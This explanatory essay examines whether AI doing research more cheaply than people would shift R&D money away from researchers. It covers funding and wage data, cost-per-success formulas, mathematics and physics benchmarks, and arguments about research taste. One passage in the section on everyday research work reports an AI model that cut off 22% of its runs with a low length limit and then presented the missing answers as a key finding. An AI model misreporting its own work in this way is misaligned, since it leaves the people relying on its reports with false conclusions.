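# If AI does research more cheaply than people, who gets paid for it?

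## How research is paid for, and the argument about cost

Research and development (R&D) is the work people do to gain new knowledge and turn it into products, medicines, weapons or methods. The world spent $3.48 trillion on it in 2024, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). Where detailed accounts exist, roughly half of the money goes to the people who do the work. In 2026 AI systems began to solve prominent open problems in mathematics, some of them for small sums. If a machine can produce a result of the same quality for less, who receives the money that used to go to the researcher? Some people think the answer will determine the future of every field, and matters more than whether machines have taste or goals of their own.

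### Who pays

Firms pay for most research. Total R&D in the United States came to about $993 billion in 2024, and the National Science Board attributes 75% of the funding to businesses, 19% to the federal government and 3% to universities spending their own money. State governments and nonprofit organisations, among them the charitable foundations, supply the small remainder. Nearly everything that businesses fund (99%) stays inside the business sector, while federal money also reaches government laboratories and universities. Other rich countries look similar. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich economies, puts the business sector at 73% of its members' R&D in 2024, up from 67% in 2010. For Britain the figure in ONS's *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development, UK* (2026) is 70%, out of £79.4 billion. (Those two shares count where the research takes place, which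 is nearly but not quite the same as who pays.)

Most American R&D spending goes to experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes and isn't research in the everyday sense. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, a release from NCSES, the US government's statistical office for science, puts experimental development at $668 billion, two thirds of the total. Basic research, which has no particular application in view, took $145 billion. Universities carry out 11% of American R&D, so professors with government grants do a fairly small share of it. University R&D was worth about $118 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, of which the federal government funded 55%, the universities themselves 26%, nonprofit organisations 6% and businesses 5%.

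### Who receives the money

Payroll is the largest item in American companies' R&D spending. In 2023, they spent $680.8 billion of their own money on domestic R&D. Just under 50% of that, $338.9 billion, went to salaries, wages and benefits, according to NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*. Another $83.3 billion (12%) was pay in company stock, and about 5% went to materials and supplies. The payroll covered 2.1 million people, about a third of them technicians and support staff, so researchers received only part of this pay.

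The share of R&D costs that goes to wages varies by industry. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, wages made up about 76% of R&D costs in computer systems design and 39% in scientific research services, according to figures in NCSES's *Domestic R&D costs, by selected industry and type of cost*.

Wages make up a smaller share of research spending in universities. NCSES's *Imputed amounts for higher education R&D expenditures, by type of cost* puts them at $51.5 billion of $117.6 billion, or 44%. Indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, made up 22%, and some of that also pays wages, though not those of researchers. Large equipment made up 3%, and software purchases were $249 million, or about 0.2%.

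Many of the people paid from university research awards are still in training. The Institute for Research on Innovation and Science (IRIS) collects payroll records from 28 American universities. Its *Federal and Non-Federal Research Funding* (2026) counts 132,779 people on research awards in 2025, of whom 42.8% were students and 20.5% faculty. On awards from the National Science Foundation, the main US agency for basic science outside medicine, 58.3% were students. IRIS classes anyone who is both a student and an employee as a student, which raises the student shares somewhat. The same universities paid over $3.4 billion to suppliers and partner institutions.

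Patent holders receive very little from R&D budgets. Royalties and licence fees made up $4.0 billion of the companies' $680.8 billion in R&D spending. Patent holders collect later, when somebody sells or licenses the product. Most are companies, which received 85% of the US patents that went to American applicants in 2024, according to the National Science Board. Researchers are paid mainly from the R&D budgets themselves. In the United States alone, R&D pay at universities and firms, including for work firms do for outside customers, comes to roughly $520 billion a year. The argument about cost is about this money.

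### Six terms from economics

A wage is the price of a person's work over a period, such as the $70,000 that a university might pay a postdoctoral researcher for a year. A worker's marginal product is the extra output from adding that worker and changing nothing else. Suppose four technicians process 400 tissue samples a week and a fifth raises the total to 460, so the fifth technician's marginal product is 60 samples a week. If each sample is worth $25 to the laboratory, it has no reason to pay the fifth technician more than $1,500 a week.

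Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, so a fall in the price of one tends to reduce demand for the other. For example, a program that transcribes interviews reduces the hours of work for the research assistant who used to type them. Complements are inputs that people use together, so a fall in the price of one tends to raise demand for the other. When DNA sequencing became cheap, laboratories had more data than they could read, and they looked for people who could analyse it. A single tool can be both. The transcription program replaces the assistant's typing but complements the work of the sociologist, who can now afford to do three hundred interviews.

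The labour share is the part of spending or income that goes to workers and not to the owners of machines, land or patents. In American business R&D it is about 62% if one counts stock pay. AI fits awkwardly into this division. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes it both as capital and as "synthetic labor", because a company owns it and yet it does tasks that used to belong to employees. For the labour share, ownership is what counts. When a laboratory drops an analyst's salary and takes out an AI subscription, the fee goes to the company that sells the system and to the owners of compute, that is, of the chips, data centres and electricity that run it. (A part comes back as wages for the seller's own staff.)

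Economists use "rent" to mean income above what it takes to keep a person or asset in its present use, usually due to scarcity or legal protection. If a statistician would stay in a job for $120,000 a year but earns $200,000 because hardly anyone else can design the trial, $80,000 of that salary is rent. If AI learns to design trials, competition could push down that $80,000 before it affects the rest of the salary.

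### Why the question came up in mathematics

In July 2026, days before the International Congress of Mathematicians met in Philadelphia, Anthropic's model Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, with an equation short enough for a tweet. ChatGPT had just solved two other famous open problems. In September, mathematicians working with Anthropic and OpenAI models solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a million dollars each. It was the first solved in twenty years. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, remarks that a few months earlier any one of the summer's results would have won a young mathematician a prominent publication and a tenure-track job. The value of a theorem to a mathematician's career had just fallen. At the congress Terence Tao, the best-known living mathematician, spoke of "a crisis in our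 mathematical values and practices", and Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Howlett that mathematicians might be the canary in the coal mine for many other professions. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, reports an open letter from forty-two fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. They wrote that in three months the leading models had gone from roughly the level of a strong student to solving several open questions at the front of research.

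Mathematics is an odd field to generalise from, however, because it needs very little equipment. A machine that can do the thinking in mathematics can do nearly the whole job. University research in mathematics and statistics cost $1.16 billion in fiscal 2024, about 1% of all university R&D, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*. Equipment accounted for $20.5 million of that, under 2%, compared with 7% in the physical sciences, according to NCSES's *Imputed amounts for total and federally financed higher education R&D equipment expenditures*. NCSES estimated about half of the mathematics equipment figure because some universities gave no details.

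Economics spends an even smaller share on equipment, about half of one per cent, so low equipment costs alone do not set mathematics apart. Mathematics also has proofs, and a reader or a computer program can check a complete proof step by step. A buyer can therefore find out whether a cheap theorem is as good as an expensive one, which is possible in hardly any other field. This makes the argument about cost most likely to be right in mathematics. University spending on mathematics is also so small that losing all of it would not visibly change the national payroll.

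### The argument in five premises

The argument concerns intellectual labour, meaning paid mental work such as research, analysis and design, whether a person or a machine does it. Its premises are these:

1. Funders buy research for its results.
2. They choose the cheaper source of equal quality.
3. AI reaches equal quality at lower cost.
4. It does so in many fields.
5. The money saved or redirected goes mainly to people other than researchers.

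If all five premises are true, most of the money that now pays researchers for this work will go to someone else. None of the premises is about research taste (skill at judging which questions, methods and results are worth pursuing) or the AI's goals, so people who accept the argument treat both as secondary.

Drug companies and software firms can fairly be described as buying results when they fund research, and firms supply three quarters of American R&D money. The description is more doubtful for those who fund universities. A grant that employs a doctoral student pays for both a finding and a trained scientist, so a machine that delivers only the finding is no replacement if the agency mainly wanted the scientist. Governments also fund some research for prestige or to keep experts available. The premise that funders buy results would be false for any funder that kept paying people for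 results it could get elsewhere for almost nothing.

Funders may not always choose the cheaper source of research. In universities, the choice is usually made by a researcher with a grant, who may well prefer to hire a student. Rules can also require a human, and a buyer who cannot judge quality may pay extra for a well-known name. If any of these were common enough, the premise that funders choose the cheaper source would be false. Incentives, however, favor the cheaper source. Mark Daley, in Western University's *Research and the commodification of intelligence* (2025), imagined laboratories that combine human effort and AI to get as many publications, citations and grants as they can. If people and AI are substitutes, Daley argues, these laboratories will move to the cheaper and more capable input, without any ill will, because the system rewards those that do. Grants also tend to go to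 previous winners, so in Daley's account a growing share of the money would go to well-established laboratories.

Daley's model turns on the elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how strongly buyers shift between two inputs when their relative price changes. Above 1, spending flows towards the input that is getting cheaper. Daley assumes that the research capability of AI doubles every 16 months while its price falls, and derives a half-life for human involvement:

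half-life = 16 months ÷ (elasticity − 1)

An elasticity of 2 gives 16 months, and an elasticity of 1.5 gives 32. Oversight, physical tasks and regulation limit how far the decline can go. Daley presents this as a thought experiment about science and engineering, without claiming that it will happen, and nobody has measured the elasticity for the AI systems of 2026. In the standard version of such a model, the half-life applies to the ratio of spending on people to spending on machines, not to people's share of the budget. A laboratory that now spends ten dollars on people for every dollar on AI would spend five after one half-life, and people would still account for 83% of its budget.

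The early stages of such a shift would therefore be hard to see in official accounts, which so far show no sign of it. In Britain, where wages make up more than half of business R&D spending, spending on R&D salaries grew by over 5% between 2022 and 2024 while spending on plant and machinery fell by almost 13%, according to *The latest figures on Business Enterprise R&D (BERD) paint a nuanced picture*, an analysis by the National Centre for Universities and Business. Firms that rent AI as a service would book it under other running costs, which barely grew. But the figures stop in 2024, and AI is changing quickly.

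The relative cost of research is what it costs a person to produce a result, divided by what it costs a machine to produce one of equal quality. If the ratio is above 1, the machine is cheaper. The premise that AI can match people's quality at lower cost fails if the ratio drops below 1 once the machine's cost includes failed attempts and the hours people spend checking, or if the machine's results are worse. In fields without proofs, it may be hard to tell whether the premise holds.

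An argument from mathematics alone is weakest when it generalizes to other fields. Most R&D money goes into development, where somebody has to build a prototype, run a trial or wait for a material to fail. Any of these steps can be a bottleneck that limits the whole project, however fast or cheap the other steps become. If most fields have a bottleneck that only people can work through, we can't infer much about chemists' pay from cheap AI reasoning in mathematics. But the premise holds even if AI can't do everything in a field, as long as it takes over work that funders now pay people to do on a large scale. Data analysis and programming are examples of such work, and almost every field involves them.

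The money saved could go to several parties. The seller of the AI system can take it by charging a high price. If sellers compete hard and the price falls close to the cost of compute, the funder keeps the saving and may pass it on to shareholders, taxpayers or customers, or spend it on more research. More spending on research is the main threat to the premise. A funder that can afford ten projects where it had one may need more people to choose, supervise and test them, and researchers could then get most of the money back. They could also get it back by owning what the machines produce, though the present distribution of patents gives little reason to expect that. This premise could be false even if the other four are true. AI would then be cheaper than people at much of their work, in many fields, but researchers as a group would be no poorer.

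### Jobs, pay and share

People who debate the argument often slide between three outcomes: fewer research jobs, lower pay per researcher, and a smaller share of total spending for researchers. An identity connects them:

researchers' share = (number of researchers × average pay) ÷ total spending

The three don't have to move together, because total spending can also change. Suppose an imaginary institute has a budget of $10 million and employs 50 researchers at $100,000 each.

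| What happens | Researchers | Pay each | Total budget | Researchers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | $100,000 | $10m | 50% |
| Half the posts close and the money buys compute | 25 | $100,000 | $10m | 25% |
| Everyone stays, for less | 50 | $80,000 | $10m | 40% |
| The budget doubles and the increase buys compute | 50 | $100,000 | $20m | 25% |
| Fewer people stay, each on higher pay | 30 | $200,000 | $10m | 60% |

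Closing half the posts and doubling the budget both bring the share down to 25%, but closing the posts puts 25 people out of work, while doubling the budget reduces nobody's pay. A change in the share, in either direction, is therefore poor evidence of whether researchers are being harmed. The fifth premise is about where the money goes, so it bears most directly on the share. Concluding from it that researchers will lose their jobs requires a further claim about the size of the total budget.

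R&D spending at American universities nearly doubled in cash terms between 2010 and 2024, from $61.3 billion to $117.6 billion. In NCSES's yearly series, wages stayed between 42% and 45% of that spending throughout, so total wages grew about as fast as the budget. That range can serve as a baseline, and a lasting fall below 42% would be a notable departure from it.

Whether a change in demand for researchers mainly affects their pay or their numbers depends on how quickly people can enter or leave the profession. The supply of scientists responds little to pay, and the economist Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that a significant fraction of extra government R&D money went into higher wages for R&D workers. He used survey data on the wages of American scientific staff. If the same holds in reverse, a drop in demand would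 at first cut researchers' pay more than their numbers. One would expect this for industrial scientists who bargain individually. A university with fixed salary scales and tenured staff can't easily cut pay in the short run, so it would more likely admit fewer doctoral students and leave posts empty when people retire.

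## What it means to match human work at lower cost

Whether AI matches the quality of human work at lower cost is hard to test from published prices, because AI companies usually give the computing cost of successful runs but not the cost of failed runs or checking. Even with those costs included, AI is much cheaper than people at some calculations in theoretical physics and some proofs. At the everyday tasks of a research organisation, its work is still mostly worse than people's.

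### When a machine is the cheaper choice

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some. A laboratory that wants as much progress as possible from its budget uses a machine for a task when

c = (m × w) ÷ (H × µ) is at least 1.

Here m is the machine's productivity, for example how many data sets a program cleans in a day, and µ is the program's daily cost. H is a person's productivity in the same units, and w is the person's daily wage. Suppose an analyst cleans five data sets a day for $400, and a program that costs $10 a day cleans two. The program is slower, but c is (2 × 400) ÷ (5 × 10) = 16, so the laboratory should use it. If the program cleaned fifty a day but cost $5,000, c would be 0.8 and the laboratory should keep the analyst.

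Jones's c is the same quantity as the relative cost. The analyst costs w/H, or $80 per data set, and the slow program costs µ/m, or $5, which gives a ratio of 16. Because the wage is in the numerator, lower-paid workers are harder to undercut. A machine may be worth using to replace a consultant but not a doctoral student who does the same work for a fifth of the pay.

Jones takes wages and machine prices as given because R&D is only about 3% of the economy. The condition applies to one task at a time, so a laboratory's overall savings depend on which tasks stay with people, and those differ by field. Under the condition, a unit of output is also worth the same whether a person or a machine produced it. If a tenth of the program's data sets are unusable, m has to be reduced by a tenth, and someone has to identify the unusable data sets.

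### Failed attempts and checking

Suppose a task takes a person 10 hours at $100 an hour, so $1,000. An AI attempt costs $20 and succeeds one time in four, and a person needs an hour to check it. On average it takes four attempts to get one success, and each attempt costs $120 with the checking, so a success costs $480. In general:

cost per success = (price of an attempt + checking hours × wage) ÷ success rate

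Only $80 of the $480 goes to the AI company. If checking the AI's work takes three hours, using the AI costs more than having a person do the work, and that would be true even if the AI were free.

| AI attempt | Checking | Cost per success | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 hour | $480 | 2.1 |
| $20 | 3 hours | $1,280 | 0.78 |
| Free | 3 hours | $1,200 | 0.83 |

At $20 an attempt, the machine breaks even when checking takes 2.3 hours. A free machine saves money only if checking an attempt takes a smaller fraction of the time a person would need to do the work than the machine's success rate. Three hours of checking is 30% of the person's ten hours, which is more than the 25% success rate, so even a free machine would not save money. When a computer does the checking for almost nothing, as with formal proofs, a machine at $20 an attempt would break even with only one success in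 fifty.

The example leaves out the cost of human direction. If a person spends two hours writing the problem down precisely, that adds $200 per result, however many attempts follow. The example also rests on several assumptions, some of which favour the machine.

The saving depends on the attempts being independent, so that a problem the AI has just failed on still has a one-in-four chance of being solved next time. Under that assumption, four such problems cost $1,920, against $4,000 without AI. At the other extreme, the AI can always solve one problem in four and never the other three. A laboratory that tries each problem once and then hands the failures to a person pays $480 for the attempts and $3,000 for the person, or $3,480 in total. The success rate is the same, but the saving falls from $2,080 to $520.

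The checker also has to catch every failure. If one failure in ten slips through, 23% of the accepted results are wrong, yet AI looks cheaper because the cost per accepted result falls from $480 to $369. Using another AI as the checker does not yet solve this problem. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 30 points out of 42. On two of the six problems, AI graders credited proofs that the official graders gave one point each.

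The example also assumes that the person's result needs no checking, which favours the person. If that result too needs three hours of checking, the person's work costs $1,300, slightly more than the machine's $1,280. If the machine could detect its own failures, a person would need to check only the successes, and the machine's cost in the three-hour case would drop from $1,280 to $380.

### How selection distorts the price

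The best-known price for AI research comes from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which appeared in August 2026. An internal version of OpenAI's model Astra had found new results on ten problems, each without progress on its main question for at least a decade. Suppliers charge for AI by the token, a fragment of text, and OpenAI put the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. That is $200 each. (The software developer Simon Willison (2026) took the $2,000 to be the price of each solution, but OpenAI's wording refers to the total.)

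There is little doubt about the quality of the results, because the model wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and nobody else had solved the problems. But because nobody else had solved them, nobody knows how many years of work a person would have needed, so there is no human price to compare with. The blogger Alberto compares the $2,000 to a doctoral student's monthly stipend, but a student would not have produced ten such results in a month, and probably not even one.

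The $200 figure is too low because it covers only tokens, and OpenAI's staff also helped to prepare the manuscripts and formal proofs. More importantly, OpenAI called the ten results "a selection" and did not say how many problems the model had failed on. According to Alberto, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that they had tried other major problems without success. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost $2,000 if the model solved ten problems out of a hundred, or $20,000 if it solved ten out of a thousand.

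Measuring the real cost of a solution requires choosing the problems before the AI tries them, so that failed attempts are counted too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) did this with 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, picked conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours, no human help, and Lean to check the result. Four models solved nothing. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, at $218 and $247. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, about forty times the cost of each successful run.

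The model made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all its attempts, it solved five of the conjectures, and the computing cost more than $220,000, or $44,000 for each one solved. One of the successful runs cost $47. A company that published only that run could truthfully say that AI had settled an open Erdős problem for less than $50.

These repeated attempts are also the best available evidence on whether attempts at the same problem are independent, and they clearly indicate that they aren't. The model solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed in all 172 attempts at 56 others. A buyer with a particular problem therefore can't rely on the average success rate, and after two or three failures, another attempt is probably a waste of money.

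However, $10,000 may well be too high for open problems in general. Bloom chose from problems still open in August 2026, after AI systems had solved several well-known Erdős problems, including three among OpenAI's ten results. OpenAI's list, by contrast, contains only successes. The requirement to write everything in Lean also adds to the cost, because a model may have to reconstruct standard results that Lean's library lacks. On the other hand, Adamczewski and Bloom found that Astra's actual prices were about twice the rates OpenAI used in its estimate, so the tokens for the ten results would have cost closer to $4,000.

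Failed attempts add less to the cost of easier problems. *Eureka* (2026) describes a service that writes Lean proofs and breaks down its $307 bill for about two thousand problems. Runs that produced a proof took 58% of the money, earlier failed attempts at the same problems took 15%, and problems it never solved took 27%. Including all failures, a solved problem cost between 1.1 and 5.3 times as much as the successful run alone. The ratio was highest for olympiad problems, which still cost only $1.18 each. Other published prices may or may not include failures. According to *h1* (2026), one system's figures for a set of competition problems divide the cost of the whole campaign by the number of problems, while some of another system's figures for the same set give only the cost per success.

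### Calculations and proofs that people had already done

Measuring relative cost requires problems that people have solved, so that there is a human cost to compare with, but whose solutions are not public, so that the AI can't look them up. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains fifty such problems, collected from specialists in theoretical physics. Many are variations on calculations in the specialists' recent papers. A world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical one, and an expert in a neighbouring field would need considerably longer. Five AI agents worked on the problems without hints, but they could search the web and run programs. Only the final answers counted, and most were numbers that nobody could guess.

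GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems correctly for a total of $116. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. On these problems, its work was at least as good as the specialists'.

An expert's day at $100 an hour costs $800, so by token cost alone, Astra's relative cost is about 340. But a physicist who uses it for new work has no answer key and has to check its answers. The last column below assumes an hour of checking for every answer, right or wrong.

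| Agent | Correct (of 50) | Tokens per correct answer | With an hour's checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.37 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $5.23 | $114 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $2.79 | $150 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $1.39 | $187 |

When the cost of checking answers is included, Astra's relative cost falls from 340 to under 8. DeepSeek's model has the lowest token cost, but it becomes the most expensive once someone has to sort out its wrong answers. As long as people do the checking, a laboratory should be willing to pay much more for a model that is right more often.

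These results are strong but have some limits. Each agent worked through the set only once, so a repeat could give somewhat different scores. Some specialists had used AI to prepare their problems, and Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked that way. In each case, a person had already turned a question about nature into a calculation with a definite answer. That work takes research taste, and the $116 doesn't cover it.

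Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose take much longer to check. In the *First Proof* project, mathematicians test AI on problems from their own research. For the second round, in June 2026, they gave four AI systems ten problems that the contributors had solved but not published (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). About thirty specialists refereed the 39 submissions as a journal would, without knowing which system had written which. Seventeen passed, meaning they were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

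ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt per problem, produced five accepted proofs for $117, or about $23 each. ProofCouncil, a program from a mostly academic team that calls several models many times, produced six for $3,186 and might have produced a seventh without a technical fault. The cost of the human work can be roughly estimated from the time contributors said they spent on their problems. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy reported four to five months of serious effort on the conjecture behind theirs, and ChatGPT produced an essentially flawless proof of the problem for $11. This comparison overstates ChatGPT's advantage, because the two mathematicians had to find out what to prove, while ChatGPT received the exact statement. Another problem took its contributors only a few hours, and ChatGPT's proof of it cost $13.

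The referees' time cost far more than the tokens. Thirty referees met at Harvard for two days. If they all worked eight hours a day at $100 an hour, the refereeing cost $48,000, or about $1,200 per submission, while the tokens for all four systems cost some $9,000. On that rough estimate, an accepted proof from ChatGPT cost about $2,500, nearly all of it for refereeing. That is still much less than the cost of several weeks of a mathematician's work, but more than the contributors' time was worth on the problem that took them a few hours. A buyer could use fewer referees, since these also judged novelty and style. A person's proof would need refereeing too.

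Many of the failures took a lot of work to detect. In one submission, ChatGPT deduced the result from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper. The theorem was nearly the same as the statement it had to prove, and the earlier paper doesn't contain it. In another submission, it made an error that the editors said a non-expert would have found hard to isolate. The referees saw a general tendency to give routine steps in full and pass quickly over the hardest ones. A checker who reads for overall plausibility would miss these failures.

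The accepted proofs were as correct as human work, but their scholarship was often worse. Several followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, one of the contributors, without proper credit, sometimes line by line and with the same labels. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism. The choice of problems put the machines at a disadvantage, because the organisers kept only those that several weaker models had failed to solve.

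By the third round, in October 2026, token costs had fallen further. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems and ProofCouncil solved nine, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the costs as $36 for Astra and $1,888 for ProofCouncil, or about $5 and $210 per correct proof. The problems and the grading had changed since June, so the drop from $23 to $5 is only a rough indication of progress. The new scale ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for a declined problem, so a system could score higher by declining than by giving the referees a bad proof. One of the five systems declined five problems and solved three of the other five.

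### Prices, bills and what suppliers spend

For the adoption condition, µ is the price the buyer pays, which can differ greatly from the supplier's cost. Chandra and colleagues ran one of their agents, the Chinese model GLM 5.3, on a $180 subscription. The same work would have cost $683 at the supplier's pay-per-use rates. Prices can also rise. *Eureka* cites a rival system, built on DeepSeek's models, that proved competition problems for 17 cents each at DeepSeek's earlier prices and would cost 49 cents per problem at the newer ones. OpenAI offers 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, so µ is zero for them even though the computing still costs OpenAI money.

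If suppliers are selling below cost to win customers and later raise prices, some tasks that meet the adoption condition now could stop meeting it. A large price rise would rule out a task whose relative cost is 1.2, but not one whose relative cost is 100. However, Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling, and faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

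A laboratory that rents a model helps pay for its training through the price, because the supplier has to recover that cost from its customers. If training cost $2 billion and the model did a billion paid tasks before a newer one replaced it, each task would have to bring in $2 above its running cost. That would nearly double the price of one of Astra's physics calculations, but the price would still be trivial compared with a day's wages. People need training too, and their wages don't cover its full cost when a university or government has paid for the doctorate.

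A large AI bill isn't evidence of a high price, because the bill also depends on how much AI is used. Nature's *AI bills can be as big as a postdoc salary* (2026) reports that James Zou, a biomedical-data scientist at Stanford, had spent "well over US$100,000" on AI in a year. At Astra's average of $2.33 per physics problem, $100,000 would pay for about 43,000 problems. Zou calls the models very useful for coding, analysis and summaries of the literature, and his spending shows that a laboratory can find AI worth as much as a salary. It doesn't show how good the results were, or whether the AI did work that a postdoc would otherwise have done.

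### Everyday research work

Most research work doesn't come as a precise problem with a checkable answer. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks of the kind it pays its staff to do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the outputs against the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Every output would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

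The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under study. Someone reading only the write-up might well have believed it, so checking this kind of work requires going back to the data.

Newer models also fell short a month later. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks, and none met the standard for employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's own benchmark index, so a high score there doesn't mean a model can do this kind of work unaided.

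On this evidence, AI does not match the quality of Epoch's staff, but it can still save money. If the AI always delivers a flawed draft of the earlier ten-hour task for $20, and a person checks it in one hour and repairs it in four, the finished result costs $520 instead of $1,000 and takes half the human hours. Whether Epoch's tasks work out like this depends on how long the repairs take, which the 65% score doesn't measure. The requirements that a model misses may be the ones that take longest to fix.

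Claude Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, without repairs, so Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Epoch also removed the task from the October test, so the scores leave out a job that AI could already do.

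## Whether taste or goals change the argument

A common reply to the argument about cost is that AI can carry out research but can't tell which research is worth doing, so people with research taste will keep their jobs. Epoch's tests on its own staff's work fit this view, since AI did worse there on open-ended tasks than on coding. Even a company that sells AI partly agrees. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, the company describes taste as an area of human comparative advantage "for now". (The producer with a comparative advantage in a task gives up least of other output to do it, even if another producer is better at every task.)

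The reply that AI lacks taste predates the systems it is about. When the mathematical physicist Peter Woit raised the question in a 2022 blog post, *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, a commenter who then worked at OpenAI joked that once AI could solve olympiad problems, mathematicians would retreat to saying that it still lacked the taste of John von Neumann and his friends. Von Neumann had warned in 1947 that a branch of mathematics far from any application could become "a disorganized mass of details" unless people with exceptional taste guided it.

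People who accept the argument about cost answer that buyers don't care whether a person did the work. The essay *Our Servants Will Do That For Us* (2026) says that we stress experience, trust and relationships when we sell our own work, but want other people's work to be cheap, fast and convenient. Some buyers do value a human maker, but the essay treats this as one feature they weigh against others, such as price and speed. As machines get cheaper and better, only buyers who place extreme value on a human maker will still choose one.

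### Two suppliers with the same results

Suppose two suppliers each offer a battery company the same ten tested electrolyte recipes at the same price, $50,000. One supplier's AI picked the compounds from thousands of candidates, while the other's tested compounds that a staff chemist had picked. The company has no reason to prefer either supplier, so the reply about buyers is right on this point.

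But the two suppliers divide the $50,000 differently, because one of them has to pay a chemist. If the chemist costs $8,000 and the other supplier's AI makes an equally good selection for $300, the supplier with the chemist has to save $7,700 elsewhere or accept a lower profit. Over time, competition would push the chemist's fee down towards $300, so whether AI has taste matters to the chemist even though the buyer can ignore it.

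The example also assumes that the AI chose as well as the chemist, which is the point in dispute. A result's value depends on the question it answers, so "equal quality" already includes some taste. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) argue that a computer can certify that a proof is valid, but that validity is only part of a proof's value. They worry about large numbers of AI-generated papers that are correct and new but add nothing to anyone's understanding. A funder comparing costs can't count a hundred such theorems as a hundred units of output.

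Bad taste in choosing projects costs more when ideas are expensive to test. Suppose one in four of a chemist's projects gives a useful result, but only one in forty of a machine's. The chemist's time costs $2,000 per project and the machine's $10, and every project needs $5,000 of laboratory work. A useful result then costs $28,000 with the chemist and about $200,000 with the machine, although the machine's thinking is 200 times cheaper. If the projects need no laboratory work, a useful result costs $8,000 with the chemist and $400 with the machine. Someone still has to find the useful result among the machine's forty, but if checking each one costs $100, the machine's total rises only to $4,400.

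The debate about taste matters to the debate about cost only when choosing the question is part of the job. If the funder already has the question, as when a firm needs a particular calculation done, the AI doesn't need to be able to come up with it.

### Three ways the choice could be paid

Suppose a result is worth $100,000 to a funder. Choosing the question takes a month from a researcher who could earn $10,000 elsewhere in that time, and carrying out the project costs $80,000 in other people's time. If AI cuts the cost of carrying it out to $5,000, who gets the $75,000 saved depends on who can choose questions well.

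| | Fee for choosing | Cost of carrying out | Left for the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10,000 | $80,000 | $10,000 |
| AI chooses equally well | $300 | $5,000 | $94,700 |
| Few people can choose well | up to $95,000 | $5,000 | as little as nothing |
| Many people can choose well | $10,000 | $5,000 | $85,000 |

If AI can choose equally well, people receive nothing from the project, and the argument about cost goes through without any exception for taste.

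If only a few people can choose well, funders bid for them, and the fee can rise to everything the result is worth above the $5,000. People would then receive more than the $90,000 they received before AI, but one person would get all of it, and $85,000 of it would be rent. The economist Lynne Kiesling expects something like this in her field. In *AI, Price Theory, and the Future of Economics Research*, she argues that once anyone can produce a competent literature review, decent code and a standard data analysis, these no longer distinguish a scholar, and judgement about what is worth studying becomes relatively more valuable. She also notes that young economists have traditionally learned judgement by doing the small tasks that AI now does. If she is right, taste could become scarcer.

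If many people can choose projects well, the fee for choosing stays at what they could earn elsewhere, and the funder keeps most of the saving. Taste would then pay little even though it was indispensable. People tend to overlook this case because they assume that whatever AI can't do must be valuable. The people who used to carry out the projects now need work, and some of them will offer to choose projects instead, which makes this case more likely. AI may also let one good chooser direct ten projects instead of one, which would affect the fee in the same way as having ten times as many good choosers.

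Taste also earns high pay only if funders can recognise it. A funder won't pay $95,000 for a choice it can't tell from an average one.

### Experiments on proposing ideas

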